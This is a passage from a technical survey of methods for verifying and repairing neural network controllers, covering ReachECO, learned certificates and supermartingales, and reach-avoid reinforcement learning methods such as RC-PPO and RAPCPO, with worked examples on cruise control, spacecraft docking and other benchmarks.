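Penalties and gradients change weights throughout the network, so a correction in one region can cause a failure in another. This can also happen in ordinary counterexample-guided repair, where a verifier returns failing states, a program fine-tunes the network on better actions for those states, and the verifier checks again. Kresse and colleagues cite Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2023) to show that such fine-tuning may never terminate. Certificate training uses counterexamples in a similar way.

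ReachECO leaves the network unchanged and overrides its action in selected cells. It needs a controller that takes the same action throughout each cell, as Trainify's does. ReachECO uses networks built from small lookup tables, which meet this requirement because they round their inputs. The patch adds a stored correction to the network's output in each repaired cell and zero everywhere else.

The difficult part is finding the right cell, because the decision that causes the failure may come several steps earlier. In the cruise control benchmark, the controller acts every 0.1 seconds and can change the relative speed at a rate of up to 100 m/s². Suppose the car is 9 metres behind another, closing at 40 m/s, and the controller coasts. The distance falls to 5 metres, then 1 metre, and then the cars collide. Stopping from 40 m/s takes 40²/(2 × 100) = 8 metres, so braking at 5 metres is already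 too late.

ReachECO would proceed as follows:

1. It computes the reachable sets step by step until one of them leads to a collision, here from a distance of 1 metre.
2. It looks for another action at 1 metre that is safe for one step, and finds none.
3. It goes back to 5 metres and looks for actions that are safe for two steps. Again there are none.
4. It goes back to 9 metres and looks for actions that are safe for three steps. Full braking works, so it records this as a constraint.
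5. A constraint solver picks one action for each cell so that all recorded constraints hold, while staying as close as it can to the original controller.
6. ReachECO recomputes the reachable sets from the earliest step that the change affects.

In practice, ReachECO works with boxes of states. One action can lead from a box to several others, each of which needs its own safe continuation. Two constraints may also require different actions in the same cell. ReachECO then goes back further to look for a way to avoid the conflict.

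The program can store states from which no available action avoids a collision, such as the 5-metre and 1-metre states described above, and treat them as unsafe in later rounds. On a smaller version of the cruise control task, this cut the average time from 163 to 29 seconds. When Kresse and colleagues supplied the exact set of these states in advance, the program took 3 seconds.

### What the repair guarantees

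Kresse and colleagues prove that any controller ReachECO returns keeps the system out of the unsafe set for the number of steps checked. They also prove that this guarantee extends to all time if the reachable set at some step lies inside the set from the step before, because the system can't reach any new states after that.

The procedure also terminates, because each failure adds a constraint that rules out the current controller, and a finite number of cells and actions allows only finitely many controllers. Fine-tuning has no comparable record of what it has ruled out. The termination proof also assumes a finite number of steps and a solver that finds a joint choice of actions whenever one exists.

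The third result is completeness, meaning that ReachECO returns a safe controller if some controller on the same cells passes the check and the search tries every action. This guarantee doesn't cover cases where the only safe controllers fail the check because the verifier's boxes are too coarse. Kresse and colleagues call exhaustive search "largely aspirational", and their experiments try only a few alternative actions. A weaker version of the theorem covers this limited search if it includes the actions of some controller that would pass.

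In the full cruise control task, the five original controllers crashed in 12% to 33% of simulated runs. ReachECO repaired all five. Of the states in the tested range where a crash is avoidable, it proved that the repaired controllers never crash when starting from about 96%. With full braking as the only alternative action, ReachECO took 19 seconds on average and changed the controller's output in about 13% of states.

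Fine-tuning did terminate on this task, at least when it was given the exact losing set. It then took 25 seconds and changed the network's output in 97% of states, while ReachECO took 2 seconds on the same type of network and changed the output in 8%. A different method, which was given only the unsafe set and fine-tuned the network with a reward for staying away from that set, produced no safe controller in five attempts.

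The second task was spacecraft docking under a speed limit that tightens as the craft approaches. ReachECO verified three controllers in 15 to 65 minutes. One needed no changes, and another needed changes in 5 cells. The worst, which had broken the speed limit in 24% of simulated runs, needed changes in 3,309 cells, less than 0.001% of its total.

In Car2D, the third task, a car has to pass two obstacles. The original controller completed 1,000 simulated runs without a violation, but the check failed at the third step. ReachECO changed 39 cells in 42 seconds, and the new controller passed. Simulated runs almost never visit some of those cells, so the failures there may have been rare but real, or the result of over-approximation. Like Trainify, ReachECO changes the controller in either case.

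### When the failure is a missed target

Docking and Car2D both have a target, but ReachECO repairs a controller only when it can reach an unsafe state, so missing the target doesn't trigger a repair. When part of a reachable set enters the target safely, the program removes that part and stops following it. The method therefore guarantees that each run stays safe until it reaches the target, or for the whole period checked if it never does. This is nearly the formula that Jin and colleagues checked for safety on B2. A spacecraft that hovers beside the dock forever satisfies it, and a repair could even cause such hovering because no constraint requires the craft to make progress.

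For docking, Kresse and colleagues report that all the computed sets nevertheless converged to the target region after more than 850 steps, so every run docks. Mandal and colleagues had not proved arrival for their own controller, which they checked only up to 25 metres from the target along each axis. Kresse and colleagues' craft starts 70 to 120 metres away along each axis. ReachECO changed nothing in one of the three controllers, so its arrival is due to the original training. In the other two, the repairs may have helped, because the replacement actions came from a backup controller that steers towards the dock.

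The methods respond to a missed target as follows.

| Method | What a failed check changes | Does missing the target count as a failure? |
|---|---|---|
| Trainify | The boxes | Yes |
| Wang and colleagues | The controller's parameters | Yes, if the system misses it within the time limit |
| Reintrainer | The reward | Yes, if the requirement is to reach a target |
| Shen and Chou | The network's weights, to shrink the reachable set | No, arrival is part of the task cost |
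| Verified Safe RL | The controller's training | No, arrival is part of the reward |
| ReachECO | The actions in individual cells | No, arrival only ends the run |

Safety failures are easier to repair than failures to reach the target, because a program can work back from the step where the safety failure happens. When the failure is a loop in a model made of boxes, the action to change could be anywhere on the loop or on the path into it. If the loop exists only in the model and not in the real system, no action needs to change.

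With a deadline of N steps, ReachECO could in principle treat being outside the target at step N as unsafe and work backwards from there. But it would have to add time to the state, which would multiply the number of cells. Without a deadline, the program needs a measure of progress to determine, at each step, whether the last action brought the system closer to the target.

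## Can a learned function prove that the target will be reached?

A function that measures progress toward the target can also prove that the system will reach it. Suppose a function V assigns a number to every state, never goes below some limit, and falls by at least a fixed amount ε at every step until the system reaches the target. V can't fall forever, so the system must eventually reach the target. For example, if V starts at 5, never goes below 0 and falls by at least 0.1 per step, the system reaches the target within 50 steps.

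A function that proves the target will be reached is called a certificate. Each of its conditions concerns a single step, so a verifier checks one step from every state instead of following runs for hundreds of steps. If the conditions hold, the conclusion applies to runs of any length.

Two fields arrived at this idea separately. Control engineers use Lyapunov functions, which behave like stored energy, to show that a system settles at a resting point, and computer scientists use ranking functions to show that a program terminates. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025) treats both as members of one family of proof rules.

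To prove that the target will be reached, a function must fall by at least a fixed amount at every step until the system gets there. A Lyapunov function may fall by less and less, which isn't enough to guarantee this. For example, if a nonzero number x halves at every step, |x| always falls, but x never reaches 0. It does, however, eventually enter any interval around 0. Outside the interval from −0.01 to 0.01, for instance, |x| falls by at least 0.005 per step.

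Certificates can prove some cases that boxes can't. One example is a number that starts between 0 and 0.5, doubles at every step and has to reach 1. The function V(x) = log₂(1/x) proves that it does, because V falls by exactly 1 per step and stays positive until x reaches 1. V has no upper limit near 0, so it gives no common deadline for all starting points. A neural network couldn't represent this V, since its output is bounded on a bounded set of states.

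If a deterministic controller reaches its target from every initial state, a certificate always exists, because the number of steps left, V, is one. For a car that needs 120 more steps, V is 120, then 119, and so on. But the obvious way to compute V is to run the car, and a verifier needs a formula that it can check for infinitely many states at once. Researchers therefore train a neural network to be the certificate.

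### Adding a barrier

The same function can also prove safety. In their second paper on spacecraft docking, Mandal and colleagues use a function V with a lower bound and two thresholds, β and a higher one, α. It must satisfy three conditions:

- Start: V(x) ≤ β at every initial state.
- Fall: if x is outside the target and V(x) ≤ β, then V(next state) ≤ V(x) − ε.
- Barrier: V(x) ≥ α at every unsafe state.

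A run starts with V at most β. Until it reaches the target, every step lowers V by at least ε, so V stays at or below β and the run can't enter an unsafe state, where V is at least α. V has a lower bound, so it can't keep falling forever, and the run must reach the target.

To prove AF(target) alone, we can drop the barrier condition.

These conditions rule out the endless loop that the progress properties in the first docking paper allowed, because a single number must fall at every step.

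Unsafe states must have V above β, but the conditions don't restrict what happens at states where V is that high. Training can therefore give a high value to states that the controller can't handle, as long as they are not initial states and no run from an initial state enters them. The conditions also stop applying once the system is in the target. Mandal and colleagues define the task as never entering an unsafe state, but the certificate proves only A(safe U target), which is enough for a spacecraft that stays docked.

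### Training the controller and certificate together

The usual training method alternates between a learner and a verifier. In the docking paper, it works as follows:

1. Train an initial controller by ordinary reinforcement learning.
2. Train V and the controller together on sampled states. The loss measures how far each sample is from satisfying the conditions.
3. When the loss reaches zero, use the verifier Marabou to search for any state that violates a condition.
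4. If Marabou finds one, sample more states near it, add them to the training data and return to step 2.
5. If no such state exists, the proof is complete.

Suppose V is 0.8 at some state and 0.9 at the next. V has risen by 0.1, so the loss at this sample is slightly more than 0.1. Gradient descent can reduce it by raising V at the first state, lowering V at the second, or changing the action so that the system moves to a different next state. Sampling around a violation, instead of adding only the violating state, is meant to correct the networks in a whole neighbourhood.

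Each query to the verifier contains one copy of the controller and two copies of V, one for the current state and one for the next. Checking many steps at a time would be impractical for docking, which took at least 50 steps on average in simulation.

The loss in step 2 doesn't include the reward. Training starts from a controller that earned a high reward, but after that nothing in the loss prevents the reward from falling.

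Mandal and colleagues also made training easier by fixing V at −10 throughout the target and at 1.2 throughout the unsafe set, and using the network only elsewhere. The barrier condition then holds automatically, since α is just above 1. The fall condition becomes easier to satisfy near the target, because any step into the target produces a large fall in V.

### How far the docking proof reaches

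Before training any certificates, Mandal and colleagues simulated controllers of various sizes 4,000 times each. Of the seven controllers they report, six docked in at least 99% of runs. They differed much more in how often they obeyed the speed limit, from 5% to 100% of runs. The smallest controller, with two layers of 4 neurons, never broke the limit but docked in only 10% of runs.

The proofs used a controller with two layers of 20 neurons and a certificate with two layers of 30. The spacecraft starts in a square around the other craft and has to reach the docking region without going more than a metre beyond the edge of that square. Each attempt had a limit of 12 hours.

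Without the fixed values, training produced only one proof in 25 attempts, for the smallest starting square. With them, it succeeded for squares extending up to 3 metres from the centre in each direction, but every attempt at 4 or 5 metres ran out of time.

To go further, they linked several certificates together. The second certificate's target is the region covered by the first, the third's target is the region covered by the second, and so on. Each certificate has its own controller, and a simple program switches between the controllers. The table shows one chain, with five attempts at each new stage.

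| Starting square extends to | Certificates | Successful attempts at the last stage | Total time, fastest | Total time, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m | 1 | 2 of 5 | 1.0 h | 1.8 h |
| 5 m | 2 | 5 of 5 | 1.8 h | 3.0 h |
| 7 m | 3 | 5 of 5 | 2.5 h | 2.8 h |
| 9 m | 4 | 5 of 5 | 3.6 h | 4.4 h |
| 11 m | 5 | 5 of 5 | 5.7 h | 7.7 h |

The times make training look somewhat faster than it was, because each total counts only the fastest successful attempt at every earlier stage. The 5.7-hour total, for example, excludes three attempts at 3 metres that each failed after 12 hours.

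The result still proves that the target will be reached, which the first docking paper did not do. Kresse and colleagues showed, by following reachable sets, that their spacecraft docks from a much larger region than this proof covers.

The certificate also gives very little information about when the spacecraft arrives. V had to fall by only 0.0000001 per step, and it starts at 1 or less. If V never goes below −10, one certificate guarantees arrival within 110 million steps.

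A controller may reach the target even if an attempt to prove that it does runs out of time. Training may have failed to find a certificate, or the verifier may have been too slow to confirm one.

### When the next state is random

With random disturbances, V can't be expected to fall at every step, because a gust of wind may push the car back. The condition therefore applies to the average over all possible next states:

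expected V(next state) ≤ V(x) − ε, for every x outside the target.

A supermartingale is a random quantity whose expected next value is never above its current value. If V satisfies this condition and never goes below 0, it is a ranking supermartingale.

For the coin that we toss until it shows heads, let V be 2 at tails and 0 at heads. From tails, the expected next value is ½ × 2 + ½ × 0 = 1, so V falls by 1 on average. AF(heads) is false, but this V proves that heads appears with probability 1.

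It also limits the expected waiting time. At each step, the average of V over all runs falls by at least ε times the probability that the system hasn't reached the target. The total fall can't exceed V(start), so the expected number of steps is at most V(start)/ε. For the coin, this bound is 2 further tosses, which equals the true expected number.

A ranking supermartingale therefore can't exist if the expected time to reach the target is infinite, even when the system is certain to reach it. *Complete ω-Regular Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Giacobbe and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a gambler who wins or loses a dollar on each toss of a fair coin. From any positive wealth, the gambler goes into debt with probability 1, but the expected number of tosses until then is infinite.

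Other proof rules cover this case. For systems whose states can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, earlier rules guarantee a certificate whenever the system reaches its target with probability 1. Abate, Giacobbe and colleagues extend this to all omega-regular properties, such as "visit A again and again". Their result doesn't cover a car with real-valued position and velocity, which has too many states to number.

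### A bound on the probability of success

If a gust can tip the car into a ditch, arrival is no longer certain, and the most we can prove is a lower bound on its probability. Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, introduced a certificate for this, the reach-avoid supermartingale. To prove that the system reaches the target safely with probability at least q, a continuous function V must satisfy four conditions:

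- V(x) ≥ 0 everywhere.
- V(x) ≤ 1 at every initial state.
- V(x) ≥ 1/(1 − q) at every unsafe state.
- Outside the target, wherever V(x) ≤ 1/(1 − q), the expected next value is at most V(x) − ε.

For q = 0.9, V starts at 1 or less and is at least 10 at every unsafe state. V reaches 10 with probability at most 0.1, for the same reason that a gambler who starts with 1 dollar, can't go into debt and plays only fair or unfavourable games has at most a 1 in 10 chance of ever holding 10 dollars. If the chance were higher, the gambler would make money on average. If V never reaches 10, it keeps falling on average until the system reaches the target, which then happens with probability 1.

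The bound can get close to the true probability of success, but the closer it gets, the smaller the average fall in V that the verifier has to detect. Suppose one step takes the car to the target with probability 0.95 and into the ditch with probability 0.05. Let V be 1 at the start, 0 in the target and 10 in the ditch. The expected next value is 0.5, so V falls by 0.5 on average and proves a success probability of at least 0.9. If V is 19 in the ditch, the expected next value is 0.95, so V falls by only 0.05 on average but proves a probability of at least 0.947. If V is 20 in the ditch, it no longer falls on average.

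With q = 1, the value at unsafe states would have to be infinite. The method can therefore prove a probability of 1 only if there is no unsafe set, in which case the certificate is a ranking supermartingale.

Žikelić and colleagues train the controller and certificate in the same kind of loop as for docking, but they check the fall condition on a grid of points. To cover the states between the points, they use Lipschitz constants, which limit how fast a function can change. If the expected fall at a grid point is 0.5, and moving to any nearby state can change it by at most 0.3, then V is also expected to fall at those states. The expected fall at each grid point must exceed τ·K, where τ is the grid spacing and K combines the Lipschitz constants of the system, the controller and V. To bound the expected next value of V, they divide the range of the random disturbance into intervals and add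 up the highest V in each, weighted by the interval's probability.

They tested three tasks, all with random disturbances, and allowed three hours for each run. The table gives the highest success probability they proved. The middle column is for a simpler method, which trains a certificate for arrival alone, then calculates what it implies about safety.

| Task | Arrival first, then safety | Reach-avoid supermartingale |
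|---|---|---|
| Linear system with two state variables | 83.4% | 93.3% |
| Pendulum | 47.9% | 92.1% |
| Avoiding two obstacles | no proof | 90.4% |

A second experiment started from poorly trained controllers. When Žikelić and colleagues kept them fixed and trained only the certificate, they found no proof for any task. When they trained the controller too, they proved bounds of 96.7% for the linear system and 80.9% for the obstacle task, but still found no proof for the pendulum. So the loop can repair a controller that is not too bad to begin with. The linear system's bound is higher than it was from a well-trained start, which suggests that these bounds depend a good deal on the particular run.

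### Proving very small failure probabilities

A proven success probability of 90% allows one run in ten to fail. Higher probabilities are hard to prove because V must be very steep. For q = 0.999999, V must rise from at most 1 at the initial states to at least 1,000,000 at the unsafe ones. If the two sets are one unit apart, V has a Lipschitz constant of at least 999,999, so the grid must be extremely fine.

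Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, train the network to output the logarithm of the certificate instead. The initial states then need a value of at most 0, and the unsafe states need at least ln(1,000,000) ≈ 13.8. The fall condition becomes

ln(expected value of e^V(next state)) ≤ V(x) − ε.

If V satisfies these conditions, then e^V is an ordinary reach-avoid supermartingale, so the proof is the same. The benefit is in the grid check. Take q = 0.9999, a grid spacing of 0.001, K = 20 for the network and a state where V = 5. The ordinary check has to use the steepest slope that e^V could have anywhere, which is up to 10,000 times that of V. It requires the expected value of e^V at the next state to be below

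e⁵ − 0.001 × 20 × 10,000 ≈ −51.6.

This is impossible, because e^V is always positive. The new check requires it to be below

e^(5 − 0.001 × 20) ≈ 145.5,

only slightly less than the current value of 148.4. For the ordinary check to be as lenient, the grid would have to be more than 60 times finer in each dimension. With two state variables, that means more than 3,600 times as many points.

The logarithmic condition gives extra weight to rare disturbances that lead to high values of V, so it is harder for the network to satisfy than a condition that only requires V's average to fall. Badings and colleagues report that the benefit of the lower threshold outweighs this drawback in practice.

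They also compute tighter bounds on Lipschitz constants. Computing the exact constant of a neural network is intractable, so verifiers usually bound it by multiplying the worst cases for each layer. This bound is often too high, because the input that affects one layer most may barely affect the next. In a small example with one hidden layer, the usual bound is 10. Weighting each neuron by its influence on the output reduces the bound to 6, and also using the fact that a ReLU neuron is partly linear reduces it to 4.

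Finally, they refine the grid only where a check fails and a finer grid could help. If V violates the condition at the grid point itself, no refinement can fix it, so the program returns the point to the learner as a counterexample, whereas Trainify doesn't test for this case.

Badings and colleagues report that these changes let them consistently prove success probabilities as high as 99.9999%. This lowers the proven upper bound on the probability of failure to one in a million, compared with 7% to 10% in the main 2022 experiments.

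### Using the value function as a certificate

Training a certificate may duplicate work that reinforcement learning has already done. Many algorithms learn a value function, which, like a certificate, assigns a number to every state. This number tends to rise as the system approaches its goal. *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Contro and colleagues, 2026) proves that, with a suitable reward, the value function of a successful controller contains a certificate.

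For a target, the reward is 1 at every step in the target and 0 elsewhere. The largest possible return is 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. If V now stands for the value function, the certificate is

W(x) = 1/(1 − γ) − V(x).

The theorem applies if the controller reaches the target with probability 1 from every state the system can enter, and if the expected time to reach it has one upper limit that holds for all of those states.

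Suppose a system is three steps from a target that it never leaves, and γ = 0.9:

| Steps from the target | V | W | Fall in W at the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7.29 | 2.71 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 8.1 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 10 | 0 | – |

W never goes below 0 and falls by at least 0.81 at every step, so it proves that the target will be reached. The mountain car's usual reward of −1 per step leads to the same W. With a discount factor of 0.9, a car three steps from the target has a return of −(1 + 0.9 + 0.81) = −2.71, and reversing the sign gives W = 2.71.

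We can see why this works from the rule that links each value to the next. Outside the target the reward is 0, so V(x) is γ times the expected next value. The expected next value is therefore V(x)/γ, and W falls on average by

V(x) × (1 − γ)/γ.

In the chain, 7.29 × 0.1/0.9 = 0.81. W thus falls wherever V is positive, even if the controller is unreliable. The fast controller, which reaches the target in 60% of runs and drives into a ditch in the rest, has a positive value at the start, so W falls on average there. The check fails only in the ditch, where V = 0 and W stays at its maximum. A verifier must therefore check every state the system can enter. Finding a set of states that the system never leaves is a separate problem, which Abate and colleagues don't address.

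If V is exact, the check only requires that V stay above some positive number at all those states. Xuan and Wang used a similar fact to identify hopeless states by their discounted value of zero.

Abate and colleagues tested the theorem on a slippery 20-by-20 grid, where a move goes in the intended direction two-thirds of the time. They wrote eight requirements, including "eventually reach b" and "eventually reach b and never enter a hole". For each one, they took a good controller, which satisfies it with probability 1, and a bad one, whose success probability ranged from 2% to 83% depending on the requirement. They computed the value functions exactly by solving linear equations. All eight good controllers produced valid certificates, and all eight bad ones failed the check. PRISM, an existing probabilistic model checker, confirmed the results.

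These experiments confirm the theorem, but on a grid this small, PRISM can check without a certificate whether the target will be reached. The method would be more useful for continuous systems, where a neural network has to estimate the value function from samples. Abate and colleagues leave this case for future work.

### Why small errors matter

The value function of a distant state is nearly flat. If the expected time to the target is at most H steps and the system then stays there, W is guaranteed to fall by γ^(H−1) per step. If the system may leave the target again, the general guarantee is smaller by a factor of 1 − γ. For γ = 0.99, W ranges from 0 to 100, and the guaranteed falls are:

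| H | If the system stays in the target | In general |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.0091 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.0037 |
| 1,000 | 0.000044 | 0.00000044 |

The fall is a difference between two estimates from a learned value function, so if each estimate can be wrong by e, the fall can be wrong by 2e. For H = 1,000 and a system that stays in the target, errors of 0.000022 on a scale of 100 are enough to hide the fall. The check would then fail for a controller that always arrives. It still wouldn't pass a controller that doesn't always arrive, because the conditions prove arrival if they hold at every state, however W was obtained.

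Raising the discount factor to γ = 0.999 brings the guaranteed fall for H = 1,000 back up to 0.37 if the system stays in the target. But W then ranges up to 1,000, so the estimates would still need to be accurate to about 0.02% of that range.

Training a certificate directly avoids this requirement, because V only has to decrease and doesn't have to match particular values. A learned value function might therefore be most useful as a starting point for the learner, which could use the verifier's counterexamples to correct it where it is too flat. Abate and colleagues did not test this.

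## Can reaching the target be a constraint while something else is optimised?

A certificate can prove that a controller reaches its target, but many controllers may reach it, and some use far more energy or time than others. An engineer usually wants the cheapest one. For the mountain car, this means reaching the hilltop from every starting position with as little engine effort as possible. In general, the task is to

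minimise the total cost up to arrival,

subject to the conditions that the system reaches the target and enters no unsafe state before then.

*Solving Minimum-Cost Reach Avoid using Reinforcement Learning* (So, Ge and Fan, 2024) minimises a cost with reaching the target as a constraint, and calls this the minimum-cost reach-avoid problem. The problem sets no arrival time, so the controller may take longer if that lowers the cost.

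### Why an arrival bonus solves a different problem

The usual approach adds a reward for reaching the target and a penalty for the quantity being minimised. In the continuous mountain car task, for example, the car receives a bonus for reaching the top minus a penalty for using its engine. A car that never starts its engine scores 0, which is higher than the score of a car that uses energy and fails to arrive. Whether training finds the successful controller that uses the least energy depends on the size of the bonus.

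Sometimes no bonus works. Suppose a car can stay at home for free, take a slow road that needs 100 steps and costs 10, or take a motorway that needs 10 steps and costs 20. It pays the toll on its first step. The right answer is the slow road, because it is the cheapest way to arrive. With a bonus B for arriving and a discount factor of 0.99, the returns are

- home: 0
- slow road: 0.366·B − 10
- motorway: 0.904·B − 20.

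| B | Home | Slow road | Motorway |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0 | −4.5 | −6.4 |
| 25 | 0 | −0.9 | 2.6 |
| 40 | 0 | 4.6 | 16.2 |

The car stays at home when B is below about 22.1 and takes the motorway when B is above that. No value of B makes the slow road best.

Without discounting, any bonus above 10 would give the right answer here. But if arrival is uncertain, the problem can occur even without discounting. Suppose the car must arrive with probability at least 0.9, and it can do so with probability 0.9 at a cost of 10 or with certainty at a cost of 11. The lower-cost option is the right one, but the car will stay at home if the bonus is below 11 and choose certain arrival if it is above 11.

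The designer can instead maximise the reward for arriving while limiting the total cost. In the road example, the car stays at home if the limit is below 10, takes the slow road if it is from 10 to just under 20, and takes the motorway if it is 20 or more. A good limit therefore exists, but the designer has to know roughly the lowest route cost to choose it. That cost also varies with the starting position, while the limit usually applies to the average cost over all starting positions.

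### A value function with a meaningful sign

To make arrival a constraint, the training program needs to know from which states the controller can still succeed. Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues (2021), in *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, compute this with a value function that doesn't add up rewards. It uses two functions of the state:

- g (for goal) is positive outside the target and negative inside it.
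- h (for hazard) is positive in unsafe states and negative elsewhere.

For each time T in a run, take the larger of g at time T and the highest h up to that time. This number is negative only if the system is in the target at time T and has been safe so far. The value of the run is the smallest such number over all T, so a negative value means that the run reaches the target safely. The value function satisfies a rule that links each state to the next, called the reach-avoid Bellman equation:

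V(x) = max{ h(x), min{ g(x), V(next state) } }.

If the controller can choose between actions, it takes the one with the lowest V at the next state.

Suppose a robot moves one cell to the right at each step until it reaches cell 5, where it stays. Cell 2 is a pit and cell 4 is the target. Let g be the distance to the target, or −1 inside it, and let h be 1 in the pit and −1 elsewhere.

| Cell | g | h | V | Why |
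|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | −1 | 1 | The robot has to cross the pit |
| 2 (pit) | 2 | 1 | 1 | The robot is already unsafe |
| 3 | 1 | −1 | −1 | The next cell is the target |
| 4 (target) | −1 | −1 | −1 | The robot has arrived |
| 5 | 1 | −1 | 1 | The robot has left the target for good |

In cell 3, for instance, V = max{−1, min{1, −1}} = −1. In cell 1, V = max{−1, min{3, 1}} = 1, because the pit's value carries back to the cell before it.

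Hsu and colleagues point out that we can't find the successful states by taking the overlap between the states from which the system can reach the target and those from which it can stay safe. The overlap includes some states from which the system can do either but not both. It also leaves out some from which the system can't stay safe forever but can reach the target before anything goes wrong.

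The equation alone doesn't determine V. Cell 5 leads back to itself, so the equation only requires V = max{−1, min{1, V}}, and every number from −1 to 1 satisfies that. A learning program could settle on −0.5 and count cell 5 as a success. Xuan and Wang's waiting action caused the same trouble for probabilities. Hsu and colleagues solve it with a discount factor, which acts as if the run might end at any step with probability 1 − γ:

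V(x) = γ·max{ h(x), min{ g(x), V(next state) } } + (1 − γ)·max{ h(x), g(x) }.

In cell 5, the only solution is now V = 1.

This version may reject a state from which the system can succeed. Suppose the robot approaches the target along a longer track without a pit. With γ = 0.9, its value is −0.8 one cell away, −0.52 two cells away, −0.17 three cells away and +0.25 four cells away. The equation therefore rejects the fourth cell, even though the robot reaches the target from there. With γ = 0.99, the value at that cell is −0.86, so it is accepted. Hsu and colleagues prove that this version never accepts a state from which the system cannot succeed and that, under mild conditions, the set of accepted states approaches the true set as γ approaches 1.

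The proof applies to the exact solution, which a neural network only approximates. Hsu and colleagues therefore put the learned controller under a supervisory program that uses a model to predict ahead.

### Giving the controller a budget

Any controller with a negative V arrives safely, so pushing V lower still has no benefit in itself. So and colleagues use this freedom to reduce the cost. Their algorithm, RC-PPO, adds two numbers to the state. One is a flag y, which is −1 until the system enters an unsafe state and 1 from then on. The other is a budget z, which starts at z₀ and falls by the cost of each step. The new goal function is

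max{ g(x), C·y, −z },

where C is a positive constant. This is zero or below only if the system is in the target, has never been unsafe and has not overspent. The cheapest way to arrive therefore costs exactly the smallest z₀ from which the enlarged system can reach its goal.

On the roads above, a budget of 5 is too small for any route, while a budget of 12 pays for the slow road and leaves 2. The smallest budget that works is 10. RC-PPO searches for it as follows:

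1. It draws starting budgets at random from a range that the user sets, and trains a controller that sees the remaining budget. The training method is a modified form of PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.
2. It fixes the controller to its most likely action in each state and retrains the value function for that controller.
3. When the controller runs, the program finds the smallest budget with V ≤ 0 by repeatedly halving the search interval. A network can also learn these budgets in advance.

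So and colleagues tested RC-PPO on six simulated tasks: a pendulum, a wheeled robot, a hopping robot, a running robot, an aircraft and a quadrotor in city winds. The other methods rarely reached the target when they were rewarded only for reaching it. With an extra reward for getting closer, the best of them reached it about as often as RC-PPO, but RC-PPO's costs were up to 57% lower. RC-PPO saved energy on the pendulum by swinging it back and forth for longer before bringing it upright. The quadrotor instead flew with the wind at first and saved energy by arriving sooner.

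The researchers also ran a large search over the weights for ordinary PPO, and no combination matched RC-PPO on both cost and arrival, so badly chosen weights are unlikely to explain the difference.

RC-PPO doesn't prove that the controller reaches the target. At the smallest sufficient budget, V is zero, so a small error in the learned value can change its sign. If the network's estimate is slightly too low, the program chooses a budget that is too small. In the pendulum experiments, controllers with small budgets saved energy but never reached the upright position. A safety margin on the budget would reduce this risk but raise the cost.

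The method also assumes a deterministic system. With random disturbances, the same starting budget may be enough in one run and too small in another.

### Requiring a probability of success

*Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (Pan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) extends the problem to random systems. The user sets a probability q. The trained controller should reach the target safely with probability at least q, at the lowest expected cost, from every state where some controller can achieve that probability. From all other states, it should maximise the probability of reaching the target safely.

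Their algorithm, RAPCPO, uses a value function that satisfies

V(x) = max{ h(x), min{ g(x), γ·(expected V at the next state) } }.

For some number M, g is −M in the target and positive elsewhere, while h is M in unsafe states and −M elsewhere. V is therefore −M in the target and M in unsafe states. In any other state where V is negative, V equals γ times its expected next value.

Pan and colleagues prove that wherever V is negative,

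probability of reaching the target safely ≥ −V(x)/M.

To see why, let u be −V/M where V is negative, and 0 elsewhere. Then u is 1 in the target and 0 in unsafe states, and at every other state it is at most γ times its expected next value. Applying this inequality step by step shows that u at the start is at most the average of γ^T over all runs, where T is the number of steps a successful run takes and failed runs count as 0. Since γ^T is never more than 1, this average can't exceed the probability of success. The supermartingale certificates in the previous section use similar one-step conditions.

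The bound can be very loose. If a controller is certain to reach the target after 300 steps and γ = 0.99, then −V/M = 0.99^300 ≈ 0.049. The theorem guarantees a success probability of only 4.9%, although the true probability is 100%. With this γ, no controller that needs more than 68 steps can get a bound of 0.5 or higher.

### Correcting for delay

To remove the effect of delay, Pan and colleagues divide the bound by a compensation factor φ, the average of γ^T over successful runs only:

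estimated probability = −V(x)/(M·φ(x)).

For the controller that takes 300 steps, φ is also 0.049, so the estimate is 1. The correction also ranks the controllers correctly in the earlier ditch example, if the ditch traps the car but doesn't count as unsafe. The uncorrected bounds equal the discounted returns, which are higher for the fast but unreliable controller. The correction gives 1 for the slow controller and 0.6 for the fast one, which are their true probabilities of reaching the target.

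Pan and colleagues describe the corrected number as "not a certified probability bound". It would be a lower bound on the probability of success if V and φ were known exactly, because the argument above shows that −V/M is at most φ times that probability. But RAPCPO has to estimate both, and it trains φ only on the successful runs it samples. Suppose a controller succeeds with probability 0.4, always after 300 steps, and gets stuck in the other runs. Then −V/M is 0.0196. If the network estimates φ as 0.035 instead of 0.049, the corrected probability is 0.56, and the controller appears to meet a requirement of 0.5.

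The correction doesn't remove a different source of looseness. An unsafe state has the value M, not 0, so a crash lowers the estimate more than getting stuck does. If a single step leads to the target with probability 0.6 and to a crash otherwise, then

−V/M = 0.99 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.198,

and dividing by φ = 0.99 gives 0.2. In this example, the true probability would have to be 0.75 for the estimate to reach 0.5.

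In each round of training, for states where the estimated probability is below q, RAPCPO changes the controller only to raise that probability. For the other states, it tries both to raise the probability and to lower the cost. If these two aims require opposite changes to the network's weights, it removes the conflicting part from each. Pan and colleagues prove that, under standard conditions, training converges to a local optimum of this substitute objective. The resulting controller may still miss the required probability, because the objective relies on the corrected estimates.

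### What the experiments measured

Pan and colleagues set q = 0.5 and reused five of the six tasks from the RC-PPO paper. They added 10% random noise to the actions of the hopping and running robots. The table gives the share of runs that reached the target safely after equal amounts of training. In the simplified version, g and h no longer guide learning, so the value function has no signal outside the target.

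| Task | Noise | RC-PPO | Simplified RAPCPO | RAPCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheeled robot (PointGoal) | No | 62% | 45% | 78% |
| Aircraft (FixedWing) | No | 74% | 47% | 88–89% |
| Hopping robot | Yes | not given | 32% | 94% |
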